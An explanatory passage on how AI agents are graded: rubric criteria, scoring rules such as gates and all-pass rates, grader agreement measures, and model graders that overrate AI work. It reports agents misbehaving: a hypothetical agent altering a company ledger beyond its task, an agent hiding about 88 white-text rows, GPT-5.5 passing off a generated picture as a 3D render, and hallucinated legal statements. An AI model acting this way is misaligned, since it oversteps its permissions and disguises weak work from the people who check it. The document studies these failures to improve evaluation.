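To validate the model grader, three experts scored 50 turns, and the grader's scores correlated with their average at 0.91. Fifty turns is a small sample from more than 16,000 runs. The experts used the same rubrics as the grader, so the result suggests that the grader applies them much as a person would, but it doesn't show that they reward the right things. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 generated the rest for people to review.

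### Useful information or a familiar style

Process scores correlate with success at only 0.47, so they measure something besides the outcome. That could be how well the agent reasons, or just how closely its work resembles what the rubric's writer would have done.

The best evidence that the process scores are informative comes from a training experiment. Wu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for having the highest process scores. The largest model averaged a task score of 0.64 after training on the high-scoring runs and 0.55 after training on the random ones, and the two smaller models showed similar differences. The task score does not include the process score, so the models did more than learn to get higher process scores. The experiment does not show which of the four qualities made the difference.

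Some of ClawTrack's criteria look more like matters of style. In one task, the agent has to reconcile sales records from three files. It gets top marks for efficiency if it reads all three in a single step, but middling marks if it reads one per turn. The finance manager who receives the report has no reason to care which it did, and if speed or cost matters, the tester can measure it directly. The same rubric also rewards checking that the matched and unmatched records add up to the total, which can catch a real mistake.

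*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trajectory against them. In one τ²-bench run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings and received full marks from the test, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. The tool flagged a comment that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again afterwards.

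The comment and the combined messages broke written rules but didn't harm the customer. The second look-up was a step in a plan that AgentPex itself had predicted. It would have made no difference in this run, although it could catch a cancellation that had silently failed.

A step therefore deserves marks if leaving it out breaks a rule the agent was given or makes failure more likely. A tester can check whether it makes failure more likely by running altered versions of the task and comparing the success rates of runs with and without the step. Grading only the steps that matter can also save money, because grading every turn on ClawTrack takes about 51,000 input tokens per run, roughly a fifth of what the agent uses.

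### Evidence for the invoice memo

The invoice rubric relies mostly on the deliverable.

| Criterion | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $54,000 as the only amount owed | Deliverable | Whether the agent worked out the figure or copied it |
| The new rate from 1 May | Deliverable | Whether the agent read the supplier's email |
| The duplicate April invoices | Deliverable | How the agent found them |
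| At least two supporting records | Deliverable and the named files | Whether the agent opened them before writing the memo |
| One page, opening with a recommendation | Deliverable | Nothing the controller needs to know |
| No altered ledger entries | End state, compared with the starting state | Whether the agent changed an entry and changed it back |

The criteria for the rate and the duplicate give some protection against lucky guesses, because an agent that guessed $54,000 would also have to give the right reasons for subtracting $6,000 and $2,000. Asking for intermediate findings in the memo takes less work than having a grader read the trajectory, and the controller can use the findings too.

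For the ledger criterion, comparing the two copies is enough if the company cares only about lasting damage. If the company forbids any editing during an invoice check, the penalty should apply when "the ledger's change log shows an edit by the agent during the run", which would also catch an edit that the agent later reversed. The order in which the agent opened the 300 files needs no criterion.

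## How separate criteria become one score

Test designers combine the verdicts on separate criteria into one score in very different ways. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from five medical tests, all on a scale from 0 to 100. On two of them, the score is an average that includes partial credit. On the other three, it is a success rate, where success means passing every checkpoint, passing both workflow and rubric checks, or earning the grade "perfect", depending on the test. A score of 40 may therefore mean that an agent earned 40% of the credit on average, or that it fully succeeded in 40% of cases.

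An example with three invented agents shows how much the choice matters. Each agent has written the invoice memo for the controller, and a grader has applied the six criteria to each memo.

- Agent A finds the new rate and the duplicate invoice but adds up wrongly, so it misses only the total.
- Agent B gives the right amount and the right reasons, but it names no records and runs to three pages, so it misses the criteria for citations and format.
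- Agent C meets every criterion but also alters the ledger.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum compares the points an agent earned with the points it could have earned:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive weights)

The invoice rubric has 15 positive points. A loses the 5 points for the total and scores 10/15 = 0.67. B loses 3 points and scores 12/15 = 0.80. C earns all 15 but loses 5 for the ledger, so it also scores 10/15 = 0.67.

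A and C tie, although they would cause the controller quite different problems. A careful reader could catch A's mistake, because the memo gives both adjustments and the sum doesn't match them. C's memo has no errors, but the damage is in a file the controller has no reason to open.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. This is acceptable when each part of the work is useful without the others, or when the user can easily repair what is missing. A survey of ten separate markets, for example, is still worth having if its coverage of one is poor. It is not acceptable when one failure spoils the rest of the work. A heavier penalty helps in that case, but only by acting as a gate. If altering the ledger took off 15 points, C would score zero.

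HealthBench uses this formula for each medical conversation. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can score below zero, and HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. The answer about the bleeding patient, with −3 of 25 points, enters the average as −0.12. Two conversations scoring 0.8 and −0.4 average 0.2. If the tester first raised the negative score to zero, they would average 0.4, and harmful answers would lower the average no more than useless ones.

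A sum also tends to favour long answers, because mentioning more things gives an answer more chances to meet a criterion. Artificial Analysis corrects for this in its headline HealthBench score by subtracting 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below. A 4,000-character answer loses about 12 points.

### Weighted trees

PaperBench's tree repeats this average at every branch:

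score of a branch = (sum of weight × score for each item directly below it) / (sum of those weights)

A tree still lets strengths offset failures, but the weights near the top largely determine which failures count. Suppose the invoice rubric had two equally weighted branches, one for the amount (total, rate and duplicate) and one for documentation (citations and format). A earns 7 of the 12 points for the amount and all the points for documentation, so it scores (0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.79. B scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. This reverses their ranking from the flat list, although the weights of the individual criteria haven't changed. Branch weights of 12 and 3 would restore the scores from the flat list.

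PaperBench includes criteria for writing and running code, which let scores rise gradually as agents improve, but meeting these criteria is weak evidence that an agent can reproduce a paper's results. Starace and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on a cheaper variant that grades only the code, and that its scores on this variant correlated at just 0.48 with its scores on the full test.

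*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a later test that covers several sciences, reports both the average tree score and a success rate, which is the share of tasks that score above 0.9. The threshold allows for small omissions, but an agent could also fail a vital requirement deep in the tree and still count as successful.

### All-pass scoring

Under all-pass scoring, a run scores 1 if it meets every criterion and commits none of the listed faults, and 0 otherwise. The all-pass rate is the average of these scores over tasks. Meeting other criteria can't make up for a missed criterion or a fault, so A, B and C all score 0.

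The legal AI company Harvey uses this rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes LAB as modelled on how large law firms assign and review work. One example task has 57 criteria for nine legal issues planted in the files. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) gives the company's reason for the rule: a memo that catches eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because a missed one could make the deal fail. This argument is convincing for missed risks but less so for minor criteria. A lawyer who was going to check the files anyway may also still save hours if eight risks have already been found.

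All-pass rates fall quickly as rubrics get longer. If an agent meets each of n criteria with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With a 90% chance on each of twenty criteria, it passes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. The same agent would pass 53% of the time on a rubric of six criteria and 0.3% of the time on one of 55. All-pass rates from tests with rubrics of different lengths are therefore not comparable. They also exaggerate progress when agents already meet most criteria. On twenty criteria, an improvement from 90% to 99% per criterion raises the all-pass rate from 12% to 82%.

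Grading mistakes compound in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, a perfect deliverable has a 33% chance of passing a 55-criterion rubric.

Claude Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase at launch with 3%, or about three of the 91 tasks. Artificial Analysis reported that it also met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, and that on 31 tasks no model scored above 50%.

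The gap was even wider on Harvey LAB-AA, a version of Harvey's test with 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models did not fully pass any task.

Real criteria are not independent. The current version of LAB-AA has a median of 55 criteria per task, and its leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, meets 94.4% of them. If the criteria were independent, the model would meet all of them in about 4% of tasks. It passes 20.8% of tasks, even though this version has an additional condition for passing, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

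Under an all-pass rate, a memo that misses one criterion scores the same as a blank page. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes near-pass rates, which allow one or two missed criteria. It counts misses instead of setting a percentage because LAB-AA's rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, so a 95% threshold would allow two misses on the shortest rubric and four on the longest.

### Gates

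Gates limit the all-or-nothing treatment to the criteria that deserve it:

score = 0 if the run fails any gate; otherwise the weighted sum

With gates on the total and the ledger, A and C score zero and B keeps its 0.80. These scores come closest to what the controller needs. B's memo is annoying, but it would lead to the right payment, and B leaves the company's records intact.

Designers differ on whether passing a gate also earns points. *PPT-Eval* (2026) describes how Mind2Web 2, a test of web agents, sets the score to zero if any critical item fails and otherwise averages the non-critical items. Under this rule, B would get 0.50, because it meets two of the four remaining criteria and no longer earns points for the correct total.

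*PPT-Eval*, which tests agents on editing PowerPoint slides, rejects Mind2Web 2's rule because it ignores real progress. In one task, an agent added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and left another diagram out of date. Mind2Web 2's rule would give this attempt zero, so *PPT-Eval* uses a softer formula that gives partial credit. The right choice depends on who reads the score. Partial credit is useful to a developer who wants to know that the agent has learned to draw the circle, but less useful to someone about to present the slides, who has to fix them either way.

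A gate can also be combined with a penalty for wrong guesses. ITBench-AA asks agents to find the root causes of failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. According to Artificial Analysis, an agent that misses any root cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the fraction of the causes it named that are correct. For a failure with two root causes, an agent that names both plus two unrelated components scores 0.5, and an agent that names only one root cause scores zero.

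#### The hallucination gate in Harvey LAB-AA

In version 1.1 of LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis and Harvey added a gate for hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. Three model graders judge every criterion, and the score for a task is

(graders who passed every criterion / 3) × (0 if the work contains a material hallucination, otherwise 1)

If two of the three graders pass everything, the task scores 0.67, but one material hallucination brings it down to zero.

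In the first stage of the check, one model lists suspected false statements and quotes the evidence. In the second, another model re-examines each item against the case documents, then upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another item. Upheld items count as material if they would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor ones appear in the results but don't affect the score. The check covers statements that contradict the documents, content attributed to documents that don't contain it, and specific claims about the case with no basis in the files. It doesn't cover citations of statutes or court decisions, so an agent that invented a precedent could still pass the gate.

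The results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* suggest that meeting criteria and avoiding hallucinations are separate skills. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of the fifteen leading entries, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. Astra for Law 6.2 met slightly fewer criteria, averaged 0.03 hallucinations and scored 20.8%. Artificial Analysis does not report an all-pass rate without the gate, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the gate.

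### Partial credit and a bonus for finishing

Some designers want to reward progress without letting an unfinished job look nearly as good as a finished one. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, set 175 tasks in a simulated software company and divided each into checkpoints worth a number of points. Their partial completion score is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

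An unfinished task can never reach half marks. On the invoice task, A and C would score 0.33 and B 0.40.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. These scores imply that it earned 48.3% of the available points on average, but only about 26% on the tasks it failed to complete. Many of its failures were therefore not near misses, which neither the completion rate nor the partial score shows directly.

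Without a bonus for completing the task, an agent's partial-credit score can be much higher than its pass rate. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness with an average completion rate of 82.2% and a pass rate of 28.0%. When the agent converted a habit-tracking app to run natively on Android, its five runs averaged 99% completion, but none passed.

How the designer groups the steps also changes the score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents on collecting and presenting information, with several graded steps in each checkpoint. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step checkpoint and four right in an eight-step one. It scores 0 if every step must be right, 0.50 if the score is the share of checkpoints fully completed, 0.75 if it is the average of the two checkpoints' fractions, and 0.60 if it is the share of all steps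 done correctly.

Partial scores need particular care with failures like Agent C's. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) gives an agent 0.2 for detecting a fault, 0.3 for diagnosing it, 0.3 for repairing it and 0.2 for causing no new damage. A harmful repair therefore can't earn full credit, but it can still score 0.8. An agent that did nothing would apparently earn 0.2 for causing no new damage.

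*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) addresses hidden violations by reporting two scores, the share of criteria met and a "Perfect" score that drops to zero if any criterion fails. It leaves out criteria that the evidence cannot settle. This is fairer to the agent, but a run with five passes, no failures and fifteen unsettled criteria would count as perfect, so the scores need to appear with the share of criteria that had enough evidence to judge.

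| Rule | A: wrong total | B: no citations, too long | C: altered ledger | Can strengths offset a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Half for progress, half for completion | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Yes, but only up to half marks |
| Gates on the total and the ledger | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | Only among the other criteria |
| All-pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

### Pairwise comparisons and Elo ratings

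Instead of scoring each piece of work, a grader can look at two and choose the better one. An Elo rating, a measure first used for chess players, summarises many such choices. On the usual scale, the probability that X beats Y is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

A program finds the ratings that make the observed choices most likely. The formula has the same form as the one from item response theory, but uses an opponent's strength instead of a task's difficulty. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The 15-point lead at the top of Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase ranking means winning only 52%.

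Comparisons suit qualities that are hard to write down as criteria, such as the depth of an analysis. But graders can let any strength offset any weakness, and one agent would still rank first even if every agent altered the ledger.

AA-Briefcase merges three ratings into a headline rating. Model graders produce two of them by comparing pairs of deliverables, separately for analytical quality and for presentation. The third comes from artificial matches in which code, not a grader, compares two submissions' rubric results. Artificial Analysis says that this combination exposes work that looks polished but is wrong. The separate ratings can show this, but in the headline rating good presentation can make up for missed criteria, so the rubric results are a better starting point for someone who needs correct figures.

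Artificial Analysis converts the rating again to include it in its overall index of model intelligence. It subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so the leader's 1811 becomes 0.66, which is easy to mistake for the share of tasks completed.

### A list of criteria or one overall judgement

An overall verdict needs no formula, because the grader weighs everything together. The human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index work this way when they decide whether a client would accept a project. On the controller's four-level scale from earlier, A and B would probably both get a 2, since someone has to correct the amount in A's memo and find the missing records for B's. A controller who saw only C's memo would give it a 4.

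Medical educators have compared the two approaches for decades, because an examiner can either tick off a checklist or give a global rating of the whole performance. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors interviewed people playing patients. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores, probably because experts reach a diagnosis with fewer, better-chosen questions, while a checklist gives marks for each question asked.

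Defenders of checklists can answer that the list had the wrong items. The invoice rubric gives no marks for each file opened, so an agent that goes straight to the right email loses nothing. Critics can reply that some qualities of good work, such as knowing what to leave out, are hard to put on any list.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 45 studies. Raters agreed about equally well when using checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 versus 0.69). This may be because global ratings capture a general skill that checklists break into pieces, or because a confident manner impresses examiners at every station.

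Global ratings also depend on who gives them. In an earlier comparison by Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), expert examiners' global ratings outperformed checklists, and having the examiners fill in a checklist as well did not improve their ratings. Some checklist items don't require expertise. For example, someone who has never reconciled an invoice can still check whether a memo gives $54,000.

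Overall judgements can reveal what a list of criteria has left out. In Harvey's internal comparisons, lawyers choose which of two answers they prefer. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) presents these comparisons as a complement to formal tests. In its preference studies, Harvey found that when both answers were thorough, hallucinations were a main factor in the choice. That finding led to the gate in LAB-AA.

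Medical schools also use overall judgements to decide which checklist score is good enough. In a method called borderline regression, examiners complete the checklist and separately rate the whole performance. A statistician fits a straight line to the two sets of marks and uses the checklist score at a "borderline" rating as the pass mark. A tester could do the same with the invoice memo by asking several controllers to rate forty memos on the four-level scale, with the ledger in front of them. If the line were 0.25 + 0.20 × rating, a 3 ("I would act on the memo after small edits") would correspond to a rubric score of 0.85, and B would score just below that.

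## Who applies the rubric and how often they are right

Every formula for combining criteria calculates the score from the grader's verdicts, whether or not they are right. If a grader wrongly decides that the invoice memo states the right total, the score is still calculated from that verdict.

Three kinds of grader could mark that memo. An accountant can open the ledger, redo the sum and notice problems the rubric's writer never thought of, but is expensive. A model that only reads text can judge a criterion quickly and cheaply, but it cannot check a citation unless someone puts the cited file in its input. A model with tools can open the ledger and the cited files itself. It costs more to run than a model that only reads the memo, and it may still miss things if it uses the software badly.

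### Measuring agreement

Testers usually check how good a grader is by comparing its verdicts with an expert's on the same work. For example, an accountant and a model might both judge the same 100 criteria for a set of invoice memos.

| | Model says "met" | Model says "unmet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant says "met" | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Accountant says "unmet" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

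*Percentage agreement* is the share of criteria on which the two give the same verdict, here 76 + 10 = 86%. That is only 6 points above the 80% a model would reach by marking every criterion "met".

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each marked "met" at random, at the same rate as before. Both would mark "met" 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time and "unmet" 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time, for a total of 71.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51. The model that always marks "met" has a kappa of 0.

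*Balanced accuracy* treats one set of verdicts as correct and averages the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. With the accountant as the reference, the model passes 76 of the 80 met criteria (95%) and fails 10 of the 20 unmet ones (50%), so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. A grader that always answers "met" would score 50%. Seeing the two rates separately also helps, because this model rarely fails a met criterion but passes half of the unmet ones.

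Kappa suits a comparison between two graders when nobody knows which is right, while balanced accuracy needs a trusted reference. Neither measure reveals mistakes that a grader shares with the other grader or the reference.

### Model graders that read text

RuVerBench, a test of model graders by Peng and colleagues, has 2,458 cases. Each consists of a piece of an agent's work, one criterion and a human verdict. In 1,615 cases the work is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens.

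The researchers first removed the criteria that their audit found ambiguous. Two groups of people then judged every case separately and still disagreed on about a tenth of the verdicts (90.4% agreement, kappa 0.808). The researchers rechecked the evidence for each disagreement to settle on a final verdict. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The best models score between the two groups of people on accuracy against the final verdicts. The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of criterion.

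| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because any verdict the two groups agreed on became the final one. The coding cases show why the researchers chose balanced accuracy. Agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 83% of the final verdicts.

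Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of grading error. In the first, the grader accepts partial evidence as if it were complete. In one condensed example, a criterion says the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the agent refuses but explains that a hidden rule forbids sharing it. The model grader passes the agent for refusing, although the explanation reveals the rule. In the second, the grader adds its own requirement. As a grader, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a research answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer had not called the filter a necessary safeguard.

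A grader's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Telling Qwen3.5-27B to pass only explicit and complete evidence raised its score on coding trajectories by 11.8 points, but the same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2. A tester who changes the grader model therefore has to test the instructions again.

#### Several criteria in one call

A rubric with twenty criteria needs twenty calls to the grader if each call covers one criterion. Putting several criteria in the same call saves money because the model reads the work only once. This usually changed the scores on research reports by only a few points. It did much more harm on coding trajectories, where Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. Every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria.

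Peng and colleagues suggest that the grader has to track evidence for several decisions across a long record of edits, failures and repairs. They ran this experiment on a fifth of the cases, which would include only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points but could hardly explain losses of 20 or 30 points.

#### Several votes on one criterion

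A model may give different verdicts when a tester asks the same question twice. The tester can ask several times and take the majority. If one call gives the correct verdict with probability p, and the calls are independent, a majority of three is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model has an 80% chance of giving the correct verdict, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 90%. If it starts at 30%, the majority vote lowers it to 22%, because most of the votes are usually wrong.

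Both effects appeared on RuVerBench. Five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points on coding trajectories, and most models gained little after three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B did 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and more votes made those errors more consistent. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points from voting.

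### Separate criteria or one overall verdict

Breaking a judgment into criteria should make the grader's job easier, and *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it does. It has 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with an average of six criteria per task. A small Gemini model judges one criterion at a time, using the actions and screenshots from the whole run. People judged the same criteria for 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

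| Model's verdict | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| On each criterion | 92.3% | 0.788 |
| On whether the run met every criterion | 92.6% | 0.849 |
| One overall pass or fail, without the criteria | 75.2% | 0.508 |

The first two rows have almost the same percentage agreement but different kappas. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement is about 64% for single criteria and 51% for the all-pass verdict. It is higher for single criteria because agents meet most of them.

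The overall verdict did much worse, but the lack of criteria may not be the only reason. The grader that produced it was designed for an earlier web test and had its own instructions. The human judges had also assessed the runs criterion by criterion, which probably favours a model that works through the same list. The result is still good evidence for using criteria when the user's request has many separate parts.

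#### How grading errors compound

Small grading errors compound under all-pass scoring. If a grader is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, flawless work has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing a rubric with twenty criteria.

Work with one fault rarely benefits from such errors. It passes only if the grader misses that fault and judges the other nineteen criteria correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. Random errors therefore tend to make agents look worse under all-pass scoring. With partial credit and equal weights, the same flawless work would score 95% on average.

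Real grading errors can do less damage than independent errors would, because they cluster. The *Odysseys* grader passed 96% of the criteria that people had marked as met. If its errors had been independent, about 78% of flawless runs would have passed a six-item rubric, but 97% did. Its mistakes on met criteria must have been concentrated in runs that failed another criterion, where they could not change the all-pass verdict.

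If a grader systematically overlooks the same kind of fault, all-pass rates can be far too high. This is a particular risk with deliverables that look better than they are.

### Model graders that open files

A spreadsheet can show plausible numbers even when the formulas behind them are wrong. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools for analysing Excel files and looking up companies' official filings. The test has 25 tasks, such as building a financial model of a company takeover. Professionals completed ten of them, taking more than 18 hours per task.

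The model graded the work once with a detailed rubric and once with only a general scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant ready for a client and anything under 20 meant total failure. Without the rubric, its scores barely tracked the experts' scores, with a correlation of 0.20. With the rubric, the correlation rose to 0.63. Finance professionals wrote the rubric, while someone without financial training wrote the general scale, so the gain reflects both the experts' knowledge and the rubric's more detailed structure.

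Correlation doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. A grader that added 20 points to every expert score would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Krumdick and colleagues found that the model grader consistently overrated AI work, even with the rubric. Over all 25 tasks, it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%. People graded ten of the tasks, and their average scores were 70.9% for GPT-5.4, 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.2% for spreadsheets built by human experts. The model grader's scores would make both agents seem better than the experts.

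The task sets differ, so the gap between those averages is not an exact measure of leniency. But the agents' work contained faults that a quick look would miss. One agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a calculation that a single built-in Excel feature can do. The figures might look right to a grader, but a colleague would struggle to check or update the file.

Human grading took more than 2.5 hours per task on average. The graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's, and most disagreements were about whether someone could verify and maintain the spreadsheet, not about the numbers. A finance analyst guided the graders and checked their scorecards, so this agreement is probably higher than it would be between experts working alone.

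### How often experts agree

Experts agree less when they have no detailed rubric. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and its files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

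The researchers count a preference for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. The agreement between two graders on a deliverable is

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

If one grader prefers the AI's work and another calls a tie, that counts as 50% agreement. By this measure, agreement between two human experts was 70.8%, and agreement between an automated grader based on GPT-5 and human experts was 65.7%.

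The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because graders who flipped a coin and never chose a tie would reach 50%. The automated grader therefore achieved about three quarters of the experts' margin over coin-flipping. The experts, at 70.8%, were not necessarily wrong in the remaining cases, because they also considered style, layout and relevance, on which competent professionals may have different preferences.

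The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Experts who recognised these habits could have guessed which deliverable came from an AI.

The automated grader also had no internet access, could run only Python programs, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of limitations like these. They recommend human experts as the main graders and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

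### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried detailed rubrics for individual freelance projects but gave them up after finding that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, they asked for one overall judgment based on a comparison with a professional's work.

The index contains 240 projects in 23 categories of work. Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's finished deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Together, the projects cost about $144,000.

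Human evaluators open both deliverables and ask whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. This wording is meant to keep their personal taste out of the decision. They choose one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
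3. It meets the same standard and is better overall than the professional's work.

The *automation rate* is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3. Three people evaluated each deliverable separately, and the majority decided the rating. They had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average. This was much quicker than GDPval's comparisons, partly because an evaluator who found a serious fault could stop looking.

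#### Agreement when almost everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best agent in that study passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of the time, so the reported figure is weak evidence that the evaluators agreed on which projects deserved to pass.

More reassuringly, when evaluators compared two agents' work and could also choose a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random choices, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful, which protects against an inflated automation rate but wouldn't recover good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using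 more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations in response.

#### The latest automation rates

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 has an automation rate of 6.25% (15 of 240 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 has 8.33% (20 projects) and Claude Fable 5 has 15.8% (38 projects).

Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher rate, such as the 16.1% in Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). The Decoder explains in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* that this figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all of the remaining 22 projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

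Even at a success rate near 16%, many projects have obvious faults. One client wanted a new 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models did, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

#### An automated grader that didn't keep up

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do the grading. The agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted one acceptance threshold so that the agent matched people's overall acceptance rate for four older models, then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

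| Models graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the human verdicts are correct, the figures imply a sharp rise in the grader's *false-acceptance rate*, the share of unacceptable deliverables that it accepts. On the older models, the grader accepted about 3% of all deliverables, so even if every acceptance was a mistake, it accepted no more than about 3% of the unacceptable ones.

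For GPT-5.5, the grader accepted 17.9% of deliverables and people accepted 6.25%. Even if the grader accepted every deliverable that people did, the remaining 11.65% were ones that people had rejected. People rejected 93.75% of deliverables, so the grader's false-acceptance rate was at least 11.65 / 93.75 = 12.4%. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives at least 11.4%. The rate therefore rose from at most about 3% to at least about 12%.

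A larger share of good work cannot explain this, because a grader with a false-acceptance rate of 3% would have accepted at most about 9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables. The threshold had not changed, so the newer models probably more often produced work that looked acceptable to the grader but wasn't.

In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally build a 3D model of the room and use software to render pictures from it. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a crude, misshapen room without surface textures. A grader that looks only at the picture would find little wrong. To notice that the picture wasn't rendered from the model, the grader has to open the 3D file and compare the two.

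The Center for AI Safety argues that an automated grader fails here because it shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. Current models are poor at operating professional design software, whether they are making the work or inspecting it. The bathroom example supports this explanation, but one example cannot show how many of the wrong acceptances had the same cause.

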